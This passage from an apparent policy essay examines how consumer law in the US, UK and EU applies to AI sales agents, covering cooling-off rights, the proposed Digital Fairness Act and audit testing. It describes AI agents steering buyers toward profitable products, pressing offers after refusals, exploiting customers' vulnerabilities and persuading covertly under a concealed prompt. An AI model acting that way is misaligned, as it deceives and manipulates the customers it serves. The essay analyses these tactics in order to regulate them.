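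A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems: an AI sales agent should not recommend anything that conflicts with what the customer has told it. This would have ruled out the 24-month contract that Tannenbaum's test agent recommended to a buyer who might outgrow the office in six months. The agent would need no new data and would not have to judge the customer's tastes, because it would only check its recommendations against what she has said. She could still buy the contract after the agent pointed out the conflict.

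Such a duty has a loophole, because an agent that never asks about insurance won't learn of a conflict. This seems tolerable for ordinary goods. But for warranties, credit and other add-ons whose value the shop can estimate much better than the customer, the agent should have to ask the one or two most important questions and use the answers only for the recommendation. A shop that finds this too expensive can still list the warranty at the checkout without recommending it.

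### Separating advice from selling

Salvi and colleagues suggest a more radical solution: separating recommendations from commercial aims. Financial regulators have tried something similar. According to Anagol and colleagues, Britain and Australia announced bans on commission for independent financial advisers from 2012. The usual objection is that somebody has to pay for the advice, and if customers must pay directly, those with little money may get none. But an AI agent costs so little to run that a shop could easily afford to give everyone neutral advice.

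A shop could run two agents, an adviser and a seller. The adviser would compare products without seeing margins or sponsorship or being rewarded for sales. The seller would tell the customer that it was now selling, then take the order and perhaps offer the warranty. This would address the problem of mixing advice and selling in the same sentence, which disclosure can't fix. It would also make each agent easier to test, because any bias towards profitable products in the adviser's answers would be a fault.

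The same company would own both the adviser and the sales agent, which weakens the separation between them. The adviser could recommend only products the shop stocks, and it would find them through a search tool the shop controls. The shop could also train the adviser to hand customers over when they are most likely to buy. The separation would therefore have to cover the product ranking and the timing of the handover, as well as the wording of the two prompts.

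The SEC presumes that a broker breaks the disclosure rule by using the title "adviser" without being registered as one. A similar rule for shops would reserve words such as "adviser" and "assistant" for agents with no sales target, so an agent trained to close the sale could not introduce itself as "an AI shopping assistant".

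## Cooling-off periods

Even an agent that avoids pressure and asks what customers need will sometimes sell them something they regret. A cooling-off period gives the buyer a set time to cancel without giving a reason. Legislators designed the first ones for door-to-door sales, so today's rules cover only some AI sales.

### Which AI sales the rules cover

In the United States, the FTC's Cooling-Off Rule (*16 CFR Part 429*) lets a buyer cancel until midnight of the third business day after the sale. It covers sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at other places away from the seller's premises, such as hotel rooms, fairgrounds and dormitory lounges. The seller must give the buyer a cancellation form and tell the buyer aloud about the right to cancel.

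A student who buys a laptop and a warranty from the invented electronics shop's chat agent gets no cooling-off right, even if she is at home. The FTC's summary of the rule excludes sales made entirely online, by mail or by telephone. The regulation itself mentions only mail and telephone, but it also requires that the seller "personally solicits the sale", which does not seem to describe a chat widget. The rule would probably apply if a salesperson brought a tablet to the student's room and let the agent talk to her. Even then, the rule would not cover the warranty if the law treats the warranty as insurance.

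European law is much broader. The Consumer Rights Directive's chapter *Consumer Information and Right of Withdrawal for Distance and Off-Premises Contracts* gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from contracts made at a distance or away from the trader's premises. The period runs from delivery for goods, but from the day of the contract for services. If the student's laptop takes three weeks to arrive, she can still return it, but her separate right to cancel the warranty will have expired. She could then cancel the warranty only by returning the laptop, because withdrawing from that purchase also ends contracts linked to it.

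The right of withdrawal has exceptions for some of the products that AI agents sell. According to LawPlayer's *Article 16 of Directive 2011/83/EU*, a buyer of digital content such as an e-book loses the right once supply begins, if she agreed to that and acknowledged that she would lose it. Better Regulation's *Article 16 Exceptions from the right of withdrawal* describes a similar exception for services that the trader has fully performed. Hotel bookings for particular dates are also exempt, so a guest whom an agent rushes into booking a room may be unable to cancel.

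Since June 19, 2026, traders must also provide an online withdrawal function, usually a button. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* explains that customers must be able to withdraw directly where they made the contract. De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* describes a two-step process that should be as easy as buying. Shortly before the deadline, Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported that France and Germany had passed the necessary laws but Belgium had not.

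The button is particularly useful when the seller is an AI agent, because it lets a customer cancel without a conversation. A student who instead types "I want to cancel the warranty" into the chat gives the agent another chance to persuade her. But according to Mondaq, the duty to provide the button excludes contracts made by telephone, so someone who buys from an automated caller has to cancel by form, email or another ordinary method.

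| How the agent sells | US federal rule | EU right to withdraw | EU button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat on a shop's website | No | 14 days | Yes |
| Outbound phone call | No | 14 days | No |
| Tablet that a salesperson brings to the home | Probably, from $25 | 14 days, or up to 30 in some countries if the visit was uninvited | Only if the customer orders online |
| Screen inside the seller's own shop | No | No | No |

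The 30-day period is optional for member states, as Better Regulation explains, and also applies to excursions that traders organise to sell things.

### Reasons for letting buyers cancel

Cooling-off periods were originally a response to concerns about salespeople in customers' homes. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) quotes witnesses from the FTC's 1971 hearings, who pointed out that people can't walk out of their own home as they could a shop. Some signed just to make the salesperson leave. One company's script for selling cameras presented the price as "only $9.97 per year", then asked the customer to pay that amount every month for 15 months. An AI agent does something similar when it describes a $150 warranty as $4.17 a month.

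Surprise and pressure are strong reasons to give customers a right to cancel after an outbound call, but weaker reasons when the customer opened the chat. Their strength is somewhere in between when a customer opens a chat to ask about a delivery and ends up discussing a warranty.

Buying goods unseen is a separate problem, whoever started the conversation. The student can't try the laptop's keyboard in a chat, however honest the agent is. The European period starts at delivery, which gives the student time to try it. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, which Sovern summarises, 81.8% of people who had bought from door-to-door and similar sellers received the product only after the three days were over. Time to inspect the laptop is little help in judging a warranty, though, because the student will find out how good the warranty is only if the laptop breaks.

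The remaining reason is that customers may regret a purchase once the mood has passed. This could easily happen after a chat with an agent that has an encouraging answer to every doubt. In the experiments on political opinions and donations, the effects had mostly faded when the researchers checked several months later. They did not check after three or 14 days, so it isn't clear that a customer's enthusiasm would fade before her right to cancel expired.

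None of these reasons fits steering very well, because time alone won't tell a reader that the chatbot undersold the other four books.

### How often buyers cancel

In 2010, Sovern's assistants called 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors and gyms. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Among these, 35% reported that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% reported that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported that at least 10% of buyers cancelled.

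The businesses that agreed to answer may have been more honest than the rest, and they could have misremembered or understated their cancellations. But older studies found similarly low figures. In the 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, nobody had used the federal rule. Very few had been unhappy with their purchases, which may explain this better than ignorance of the right to cancel. In another study that year, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

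Customers seem to return goods more often than they cancel contracts. Sovern cites a return rate of 8.77% of retail sales in 2012, although this includes unwanted gifts and fraudulent returns. In Tannenbaum's trial, the rate was about 4%. A shopper who has received a disappointing lamp has better evidence that she made a mistake than someone who signed up for a service that hasn't begun.

The right to cancel may help customers even if few use it. Sovern later pointed out, in Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), that businesses may be offering better deals because customers could cancel. But this deterrent probably isn't strong. If a pushy agent sells ten extra warranties at a profit of $50 each and two buyers cancel, the shop still earns an extra $400. That 20% cancellation rate would be extraordinarily high by the standards of Sovern's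 survey.

Several psychological tendencies may explain why people don't cancel. People grow attached to things quickly. In one experiment that Sovern describes, 89% of people given a mug refused to swap it for a candy bar, and 90% of those given the candy bar refused to swap it for the mug. People also tend to leave things as they are and to ignore evidence that they chose badly. In 1981, about a quarter of the few dissatisfied buyers who took no action said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. Such embarrassment may be less of an obstacle when the seller is a machine.

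The right to cancel can help the seller. Buyers overestimate how likely they are to cancel, so "you can always change your mind" is an effective answer to hesitation. One business told Sovern's assistants that it mentioned the right when a customer was "hemming and hawing". An AI agent could learn to offer this reassurance in every chat. It would be true, but most customers who relied on it would never cancel.

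### Telling buyers about the right

Customers seem more likely to use a cooling-off period when the seller tells them about it in person as well as in writing. Among businesses that gave only written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also told customers in person. Sovern therefore recommends that the law require both kinds of notice.

This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the businesses chose for themselves whether to mention the right, and those that did may have differed in other ways. Some deliberately didn't mention it, including one that feared doing so might "induce a cancellation". Sovern also reports that businesses that told customers about the right were more than twice as likely to have a cancellation rate above 1%. But 11 of them had given vague answers such as "very few", which Sovern counted as 1% to 5%. If those answers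 meant less than 1%, the rate would be above 1% at about 33% of the businesses that told customers and 20% of those that didn't, a smaller difference. The vague answers don't affect the comparison of businesses where nobody cancelled.

An AI agent can give the cancellation notice in the conversation at almost no cost, and software can ensure that it always does. The agent could also send a reminder two days before the cooling-off period ends. Human sellers have little reason to send one, and a trader would probably let its agent do so only if forced to.

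A reminder that asks customers for a decision might work better than one that only restates their right to cancel. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports research at Deakin University in which customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

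### What steered buyers do when they find out

The book experiment gives a rough idea of how buyers would react if they learned that an agent had steered them. When participants found out which books were sponsored and could again swap their book for $1, the number who kept a book from the persuasive chatbot fell by about one in seven, on net.

Some of this was not a reaction to persuasion. With the neutral chatbot, which had only listed sponsored books first, 14 of about 122 keepers gave up their book and one person switched back, a net loss of about one in nine. Some participants evidently disliked learning that a book was sponsored even when the chatbot hadn't promoted it, and a few may have had second thoughts because they were asked twice. The share who gave up a book because the chatbot had talked them into choosing it could therefore be quite small. But these figures include people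 who had chosen unsponsored books, so the reaction may have been stronger among those the chatbot steered.

The experiment doesn't show how many people would cancel a real purchase. Customers have more reason to cancel than participants did, because they get back the full price rather than a dollar. When Salvi and colleagues offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the money. But participants could change their choice with one click in the same session, whereas a buyer at home has to remember the deadline and act.

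The experiment does show that the information changed some decisions, and that the label during the chat was no substitute for it. Without the information, a buyer whom the agent steered has no more reason to cancel on the fourteenth day than on the first.

A right to cancel would therefore protect steered buyers better if it came with an explanation after the sale. The law could require the invented shop to write to the student the next day: "We instructed our sales agent to promote this warranty, and we earn $50 from it. You can cancel until June 14." This message is more explicit than a "Sponsored" label, and it arrives when the agent is no longer there to argue against it. The Council of the EU (2023) expected the withdrawal button to make consumers more aware of their right to cancel, but the button doesn't give them a reason to cancel.

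The notice would depend on the trader's honesty. A shop that hides its instructions during the chat may also leave them out of the notice, and an authority would need access to the system prompt to prove the omission. Even a truthful notice would probably leave most sales in place, since six of seven keepers in the experiment, on net, stayed with their book.

### Waiting before the sale

A customer who does nothing during a cooling-off period keeps the product. Lawmakers can instead make the seller wait before completing the sale, so that it goes through only if the customer then chooses to buy.

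Britain introduced such a wait in September 2015 for guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which car dealers sell alongside cars. If a car is written off, GAP insurance covers some or all of the difference between what the ordinary insurer pays and what the owner originally paid or still owes. The dealer must give the customer information about the cover and then wait two clear days before completing the sale, although the customer can choose to come back and complete it the next day. Australia introduced a four-day wait for most add-on insurance in October 2021. The wait starts once the customer has committed to the main product and received the required information.

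Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later estimated that its rule had reduced dealers' sales of GAP insurance by roughly a fifth. That is much larger than the cancellation rates in Sovern's survey, although the products and countries differ. The estimate doesn't show whether the people who dropped out were those who didn't need the cover. The product also remained poor value despite the wait, and in early 2024 the authority got most insurers to pause sales because they were paying out only about 6% of premiums in claims. The Australian rule is harder to assess from sales figures because some insurers had stopped selling add-on cover through car dealers before it began.

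Both designs would be easy to apply to the $150 laptop warranty. The agent could explain the cover during the chat, but the shop could not take the order for it until two or four days later.

| Rule | If the student does nothing | What it costs a student who is sure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days to cancel | She keeps the warranty | Nothing |
| 14 days to cancel, with a notice about the steering | She keeps the warranty | Reading one message |
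| Two-day wait, with early purchase on request | She has no warranty | Coming back the next day |
| Four-day wait for everyone | She has no warranty | Coming back after four days |

The wait itself would cost a sure buyer very little. The student who cycles with her laptop, for example, has a 40% chance of a $400 repair over three years. If that risk is spread evenly, four days without cover would cost her about 58 cents on average. They would cost her nothing if the laptop hasn't arrived yet, as often happens with online orders.

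A bigger harm is that some customers who would benefit from buying forget to come back. On the earlier invented figures, the warranty is worth $10 more than its price to the cyclist and $102 less than its price to a student who keeps her laptop on a desk. A wait that stops both from buying does more good than harm if more than about 9% of the people it stops are like the student. This calculation leaves out peace of mind. If every buyer also values that at $60, the cyclist loses $70 by forgetting and the student saves only $42. The wait then does more good than harm only if more than about 63% of the people it stops are like the student.

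The case for a wait therefore depends on how many buyers the product suits. A wait is reasonable for warranties and other add-ons if few customers claim on them and the seller knows this much better than the customers do. The British version seems better because it lets a determined customer buy sooner. A wait would make little sense for the laptop, which the student may need for an essay due on Monday. A right to return it protects her better, and American buyers would benefit from that right in chat sales too.

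An AI agent could start a second sales conversation as soon as the two days are over, using its record of every objection the student raised to prepare a better answer to each. The shop should therefore be allowed only one message when the wait ends, with the price, the terms and a link to buy. The agent should discuss the warranty again only if she asks.

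## British guidance and the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act

A rule that an AI agent must accept the first refusal, or tell buyers afterwards that it steered them, would go further than current law. The need for such rules depends on how much existing law covers, and British and EU authorities answered that question differently in 2026. In March, the CMA told businesses that consumer law applies to AI agents just as it does to staff. In November, the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's main law on unfair selling and adding new rules for digital markets, including some about AI agents.

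### Answering for an agent as for an employee

Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. If the fictional electronics shop rents its agent from a vendor and an update makes the agent offer discounts that don't exist, the shop has misled its customers and can't avoid responsibility by blaming the vendor.

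The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover if its AI agent breaks consumer law, as Ashurst's *Free agent* notes, and the business may also have to compensate customers. The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, so the CMA can fine a business only for breaking the law that the guidance explains.

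Under that advice, a business should consider telling customers that they are dealing with AI, and should tell them if knowing this might affect their decisions. It should test the agent before using it, have an experienced person review its conversations regularly, and correct the prompts quickly when something goes wrong. The agent must not mislead customers, either by what it tells them or by what it leaves out. For example, it could mislead a customer about the $150 warranty by describing the cover for a broken screen without mentioning a large excess that the customer must pay first.

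The guidance's closest example to steering is a service that uses an AI agent to find customers the cheapest deals. The CMA expects such a service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranked the results and what links it has with suppliers. A shop whose search tool puts high-margin laptops first resembles a comparison service that hides its links with suppliers. But the shop could argue that nobody expects it to compare the whole market. The guidance has no example of an agent that sells one trader's own stock.

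The CMA's advice to businesses also has no example of an agent that presses a customer to buy. The British bans on harassment and undue influence apply to AI agents, but traders have to work out for themselves how many times an agent may offer a warranty. On the same day, the CMA published a more forward-looking research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), about agents that act for people instead of only helping them decide. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026), the paper includes deceptive design among the risks that increase with these systems' autonomy. The advice to businesses does not address that risk in sales conversations.

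In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held an airline liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website in 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but Air Canada didn't accept applications after the journey. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's reply, but the tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation. The reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another.

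The decision doesn't bind other courts. It was also an easy case, because the chatbot's answer was plainly false and Moffatt had kept a screenshot of it. If a chatbot steers a reader towards a sponsored novel, she has no false statement to show a tribunal and usually doesn't know she has anything to complain about.

American states also rely on general consumer law. In April 2024, the attorney general of Massachusetts advised businesses that the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers AI. That September, Texas used its deceptive practices law to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, over claims about the software's accuracy. Because the Texas case, like the Air Canada case, was about factual accuracy, it doesn't show how a court would treat an agent that steers customers with true statements.

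### What the Commission has proposed

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, is still a proposal. It would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and move its contents into a regulation. National parliaments have to turn a directive into their own laws, so there are now 27 versions of the European rules on unfair selling. The regulation would apply directly and replace them all.

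The change is also meant to let the Commission investigate the largest cases itself, because it can only enforce rules that apply directly, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. It could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but only for "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Current EU rules define these as infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, which together must have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. Amazon could meet that condition, but a shop that sells laptops only in Belgium and France could not. In smaller cross-border cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

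The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a set of experts' comments on the proposal, quotes a timetable under which the whole regulation would be binding by 2030 at the latest. Traders could be using quite different agents by then.

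### Is a chatbot's reply part of an interface?

Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. This most obviously applies to buttons, menus and timers. An AI agent can have much the same effect through what it says, but whether Article 10 covers this depends largely on whether the agent's words count as part of the interface.

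Article 10 probably covers chat agents. Its wording comes from the Digital Services Act, which defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. A chat agent is software that the shop designs by writing the system prompt and operates by letting it talk to customers. A trader could object that the chat window is the interface and the conversation is its content, just as a web page differs from the article on it. This objection is less convincing for a chat agent than for an article, since the conversation is how the customer searches the catalogue, puts a laptop in the basket and declines the warranty.

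The objection is stronger for an agent that phones people. The agent is still software, but few people would describe a phone call as an online interface. If a court agreed that it isn't one, the customers the agent phones would have to rely on the older rules on aggressive selling, which the proposal keeps.

The Commission's proposal would also extend the blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances to 62 entries, ten of them on deceptive design, according to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The ten include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also mentions fake notifications, making refusal deliberately complicated, and repeatedly trying to get people to reverse a decision. The table applies the proposal to the laptop chat.

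| What the shop's agent does | Part of the proposal | Banned? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "last one at $900" when the shop has forty | New blacklist | Yes |
| Offers the warranty a third time after two refusals | New blacklist | Probably |
| Responds to a refusal with "So you'd rather leave it unprotected?" | New blacklist | Probably |
| Describes the $900 laptop warmly and the $600 one flatly | Article 10 | Uncertain |
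| Writes "Before you go, there's one more offer" | Article 10 | Uncertain |

If the blacklist had an entry on scarcity, an authority would only have to show that the shop had more laptops than it claimed, not that the claim was likely to affect the average customer's decision. The entry's exact wording will matter. Emma Sleep's view count may have been accurate, so a ban on false claims might have missed it, but it would probably have been covered by a ban on creating an impression of scarcity.

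The entry on repeated attempts would be the bigger change for AI agents, because they can persist with almost no effort. It would make something close to a limit on sales attempts legally binding. Traders will want to know whether answering a customer who asks "Isn't that expensive?" counts as an attempt to reverse a decision, so it would help if the final text distinguished objections from refusals.

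Steering through product descriptions isn't on the published lists of examples, so an authority would have to use Article 10's general ban. Under the existing directive, a practice materially distorts economic behaviour only if it appreciably impairs the customer's ability to make an informed decision and so leads her to a different one. The persuasive chatbot in the book experiment more than doubled the choice of sponsored titles, but an authority would also have to show that such a chatbot impaired customers' ability to decide. The shop would reply that it gave the student true information about both laptops and only showed more enthusiasm for one, as human sellers do every day.

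An authority could reasonably answer that a customer who reads a fair description of one laptop and a grudging description of another has less information about the second, so she is less able to compare them. The authority's case would be much stronger if the system prompt included an instruction to undersell the cheaper laptop. But no court has decided such a case, and a trader could reasonably expect to win if the agent's preference was mild.

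The hint at a further offer is also legally uncertain because it may only keep the customer in the chat for another minute without selling her anything. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal confirms that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". An authority could therefore act against a tactic that manipulates people into staying, even if they buy nothing. This would help most with companion chatbots, where the experiment on goodbyes found that such hints work, but it would also cover a shop's agent if its chat counts as a service.

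The Commission could add new deceptive designs to the blacklist without waiting for a new law. Consumer-law scholars Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. Their point applies well to AI sellers, which can use the same tactic in a chat window and on the phone. If the Commission could ban the tactic only in chat, traders would have a reason to move it to the phone.

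### Personal details, prices and vulnerable customers

Two further articles limit how a trader may use personal data. Article 12 prohibits a trader from using profiling to target advertisements if it knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions. Article 13 prohibits a trader from using profiling to personalise prices if the prices are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

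Neither article was written with a conversation in mind. If the student mentions that her anxiety gets worse whenever her computer fails, and the agent uses this to sell her the warranty, it has used health data in a sales pitch. It is debatable whether the agent has also targeted an advertisement by profiling, because she volunteered the detail and the agent only replied. The final text could remove the doubt by stating that a sales message written for one customer counts as a targeted advertisement.

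A customer's remark about her father's death would probably fall outside Article 12, because bereavement isn't on the list of sensitive data. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in Article 12. Where AI sales agents are concerned, this is probably the most unfortunate omission in the proposal, because they can find a customer's vulnerability during the chat without holding any sensitive data about her.

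The rule on prices also leaves out most customers. If the agent charges $150 for the warranty but offers it for $120 to anyone who hesitates, an adult who isn't vulnerable would have no protection under Article 13. Other EU rules already require the shop to tell her if it used automated decisions to personalise the price, though. The shop also wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. That is sensible for privacy, but it gives the shop a reason not to have its agent ask. If a customer writes "I'm 15", the shop knows she is a minor, provided that the law treats what she tells the agent as known to the shop.

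The proposal changes the definition of vulnerability. The directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, to which the proposal adds any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as progress because it recognises that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), describes online vulnerability as situational and includes exhaustion, loneliness and money worries among its causes. A student's tiredness at two in the morning would probably not be grave enough to meet the proposed definition, even though the agent might persuade her much more easily then than at noon.

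The proposal would also give customers access to human customer service, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). They currently have that right only for financial services.

### Agents that buy for the customer

Articles 26 and 27 are the proposal's only articles written specifically for automated systems. The proposal defines an automated system as software that can, without human intervention, act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract. The law firm William Fry reads Article 26 as covering both a retailer's own shopping assistant and independent agents that buy from many shops (*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, Legal 500, 2026).

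That reading seems right for only some shop agents. Amazon's assistant can automatically buy an item once the price falls to a level the customer has chosen, so it concludes a contract for her. The electronics shop's agent recommends a laptop and puts it in the basket, but the student places the order. The agent may accept her order for the shop, but it makes no decision on her behalf. Ordinary AI sales agents work this way, so they would probably fall outside Article 26.

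When the article does apply, the customer has to choose on first use how much freedom the agent gets. She can confirm every contract, confirm only some (such as those above a set price) or let the agent buy without asking. She can change this choice at any time. Before asking her to confirm a contract, the agent must show her basic information about it, including the price and the merchant's identity.

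The most demanding rule applies when the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has any conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent must then disclose this and wait for the customer's confirmation, however much freedom she has given it. Sponsored suggestions are one of the proposal's examples. Dolejš reports that Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the Commission used in its impact assessment, sees the disclosure as a way to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents".

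It is less clear how the rule would apply when the provider and the merchant are the same company, since a shop has an interest in selling its own goods. If that interest counts as a conflict, an assistant such as Amazon's would always have to ask before buying goods that Amazon itself sells, which would leave little use for the option of buying without confirmation. If it doesn't count, the rule misses the most obvious conflict. The second reading fits the phrase "conflict of interest with the merchant" somewhat better, but the first gives customers more protection.

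The agent also asks "Shall I order it?" only after it has selected and described the laptops. The labelled version of the book experiment suggests that most steered customers would confirm the order. Requiring confirmation will do more to prevent purchases the customer never wanted than to correct choices the agent has shaped.

A trader could also use its agent to persuade the customer to give up confirmation, for example by saying, "You're busy. Shall I just take care of these things from now on?" Article 29 may prevent this, because it prohibits any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. The rules would be clearer if they stated explicitly that a seller's agent may explain the settings but not recommend one.

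Article 26 doesn't apply to financial services. If the $150 warranty counts as insurance, the law could therefore require an automated system to ask the student before it buys the $900 laptop but not before it buys the warranty, whose value is much harder for her to judge. Other EU rules on financial contracts would still protect her, but they don't give her the same choice of settings.

Article 27 eases the duty to provide information when both sides use automated systems. This makes some sense, because a buying agent doesn't need a prominent summary of the price. But a selling agent might learn to exploit the weaknesses of buying agents, and the customer would have even less chance to notice. Article 27 would make more sense if the customer could still get a full record of the exchange afterwards.

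### The AI Act's threshold of harm

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. Subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones are illegal if they materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban with the same threshold of harm covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

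Most selling does not cause enough harm to meet the threshold. In the book experiment, the agent with the concealed prompt was instructed to persuade people without arousing suspicion, so its technique was arguably deceptive on purpose. But a reader who ends up with a slightly less suitable novel has not suffered significant harm, and neither has a student who keeps her laptop on a desk and loses $102 on average by buying the warranty. An agent that manipulated a pensioner into putting her savings into a worthless investment would much more clearly meet the threshold.

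If the shop sold the warranty to 10,000 customers like the student who works at a desk, those customers would lose about $1 million in total. Article 5 refers to harm to a person or a "group of persons", so a regulator could try adding their losses together. Courts may be reluctant to accept this, because almost any successful sales trick would then cause significant harm once enough people had fallen for it. The Act's preamble also excludes common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws. In practice, the legitimacy of an ordinary sales tactic has to be judged under consumer law first, and Article 5 adds a heavier penalty for the worst cases.

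### Would new rules duplicate the old ones?

*EU threatens significant fines for unfair online trade practices* (Foo and Biesemans, 2026) reports that some businesses have criticised the proposal for overlapping with existing laws. The Chartered Governance Institute lists four EU laws that are already relevant to addictive design: the directive on unfair practices, the Digital Services Act, the data protection regulation and the AI Act. A small shop could need advice on three of them to find out whether its agent may mention a customer's illness.

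The better argument against new rules is that it may be too early to judge the existing ones. A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act* describes the recent round of European consumer rules as "still bedding down", with more cross-border investigations and class actions every year. If authorities are only now starting to use their powers, nobody can tell whether the old rules are too weak or have just rarely been enforced. New rules would bring new disputes about their meaning, and would add legal costs for honest traders without stopping dishonest ones. A general ban also covers tactics that nobody has thought of yet, unlike a list of banned ones.

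Both sides can quote the Commission's review of consumer law, which found that the existing directives remain necessary and that their broad principles have given businesses enough certainty, but also that there are gaps and legal uncertainties. The review covered 2017 to 2023, when hardly any traders had an agent like those in the recent trials, so it provides little evidence about AI selling for either side.

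Supporters can argue for new rules even if the tactics are already illegal. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says the law hasn't stopped such design from spreading. She thinks authorities have achieved little by proving unfairness case by case, and that clear bans would set firmer limits. The case against Emma Sleep supports her view, since it took years to deal with even countdown timers that everyone could see.

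EDRi (2026) adds that legislators drafted the current rules before profiling and self-learning optimisation became common. This argument applies well to AI agents that learn from successful sales, because such an agent can start using a forbidden tactic without anyone having chosen it. A blacklist helps because an authority could act on the agent's third request without knowing why the agent made it.

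Busch's argument concerns gaps in the law rather than enforcement. Tamim (2025) summarises it in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*: consumer law must be adapted to work when machines carry out transactions. Duties to show information before a purchase achieve nothing if no person reads it. Busch now thinks the proposal closes gaps left by the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, including one on AI buying agents. This is the strongest case for new law, and the objection that the proposal duplicates existing law hardly applies to it. But it concerns agents that buy, so it does little to justify new rules for an agent that sells laptops.

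In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC estimates that unfair digital practices cause at least €7.9 billion of financial harm a year. The Commission expects its measures to prevent up to €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of people's lost time. Both totals cover subscription traps, games and much else, and neither shows how much of the harm comes from AI agents.

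The CMA could tell traders in 2026 that existing rules were enough partly because Parliament had strengthened them in 2024. The changes included a new power to impose fines and a blacklist entry on persistent selling that can apply to a chat. Britain and the EU therefore disagree more about whether AI agents need their own rules than about whether the 2005 rules needed work.

Higher fines help only if authorities find the violations. Suppose a retailer with a worldwide turnover of €50 million earns an extra €200,000 because its agent illegally pressures customers. Under the British limit of 10%, the maximum fine would be €5 million, and the pressure would become unprofitable, on average, if the chance of that fine exceeded 4%. Under the Commission's 6% limit, the maximum would be €3 million, and the chance would have to exceed 6.7%. Actual fines are usually far below the maximum, so the chance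 of being caught would have to be much higher.

The new blacklist is useful for AI sales agents because it lets people settle disputes about false scarcity and repeated offers by checking a transcript. Most of Article 26 will not affect ordinary shop agents. Parliament and the member states could improve the proposal considerably by stating in Article 10 that operating an interface includes whatever an automated system tells the customer through it, in writing or aloud. Without that statement, the first trader to face a case over its agent's product descriptions will argue that the law covers only interface features such as buttons, not what the agent says.

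## Testing whether an AI seller keeps the rules

Regulators and researchers have long used mystery shoppers, trained people who pose as customers, to check human sellers, as in the audits of Indian insurance agents. When the seller is a chat agent, a program can play the customer. It can hold hundreds of conversations overnight, use the same words each time and keep every reply. At Javo's $0.06 per conversation, answering 3,000 test chats would cost a shop about $180.

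A single conversation can prove that an agent made a false claim, but it is weak evidence of how the agent usually behaves, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The tester therefore runs many conversations that differ in only one detail, chosen to suit the rule being tested, and compares the averages.

### Steering and suitability

To test for steering, the tester changes which product earns the seller more and checks whether the agent's recommendations change. Suppose the invented electronics shop stocks two laptops with the same price, specifications and ratings. In half the conversations, the first laptop earns the shop $90 and the second earns $30. In the other half, the tester swaps these margins. An agent that ignores margins will recommend the more profitable laptop about half the time. If the tested agent recommends it in 240 of 400 conversations, the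 rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 65%. Chance would rarely produce a rate this far from 50%.

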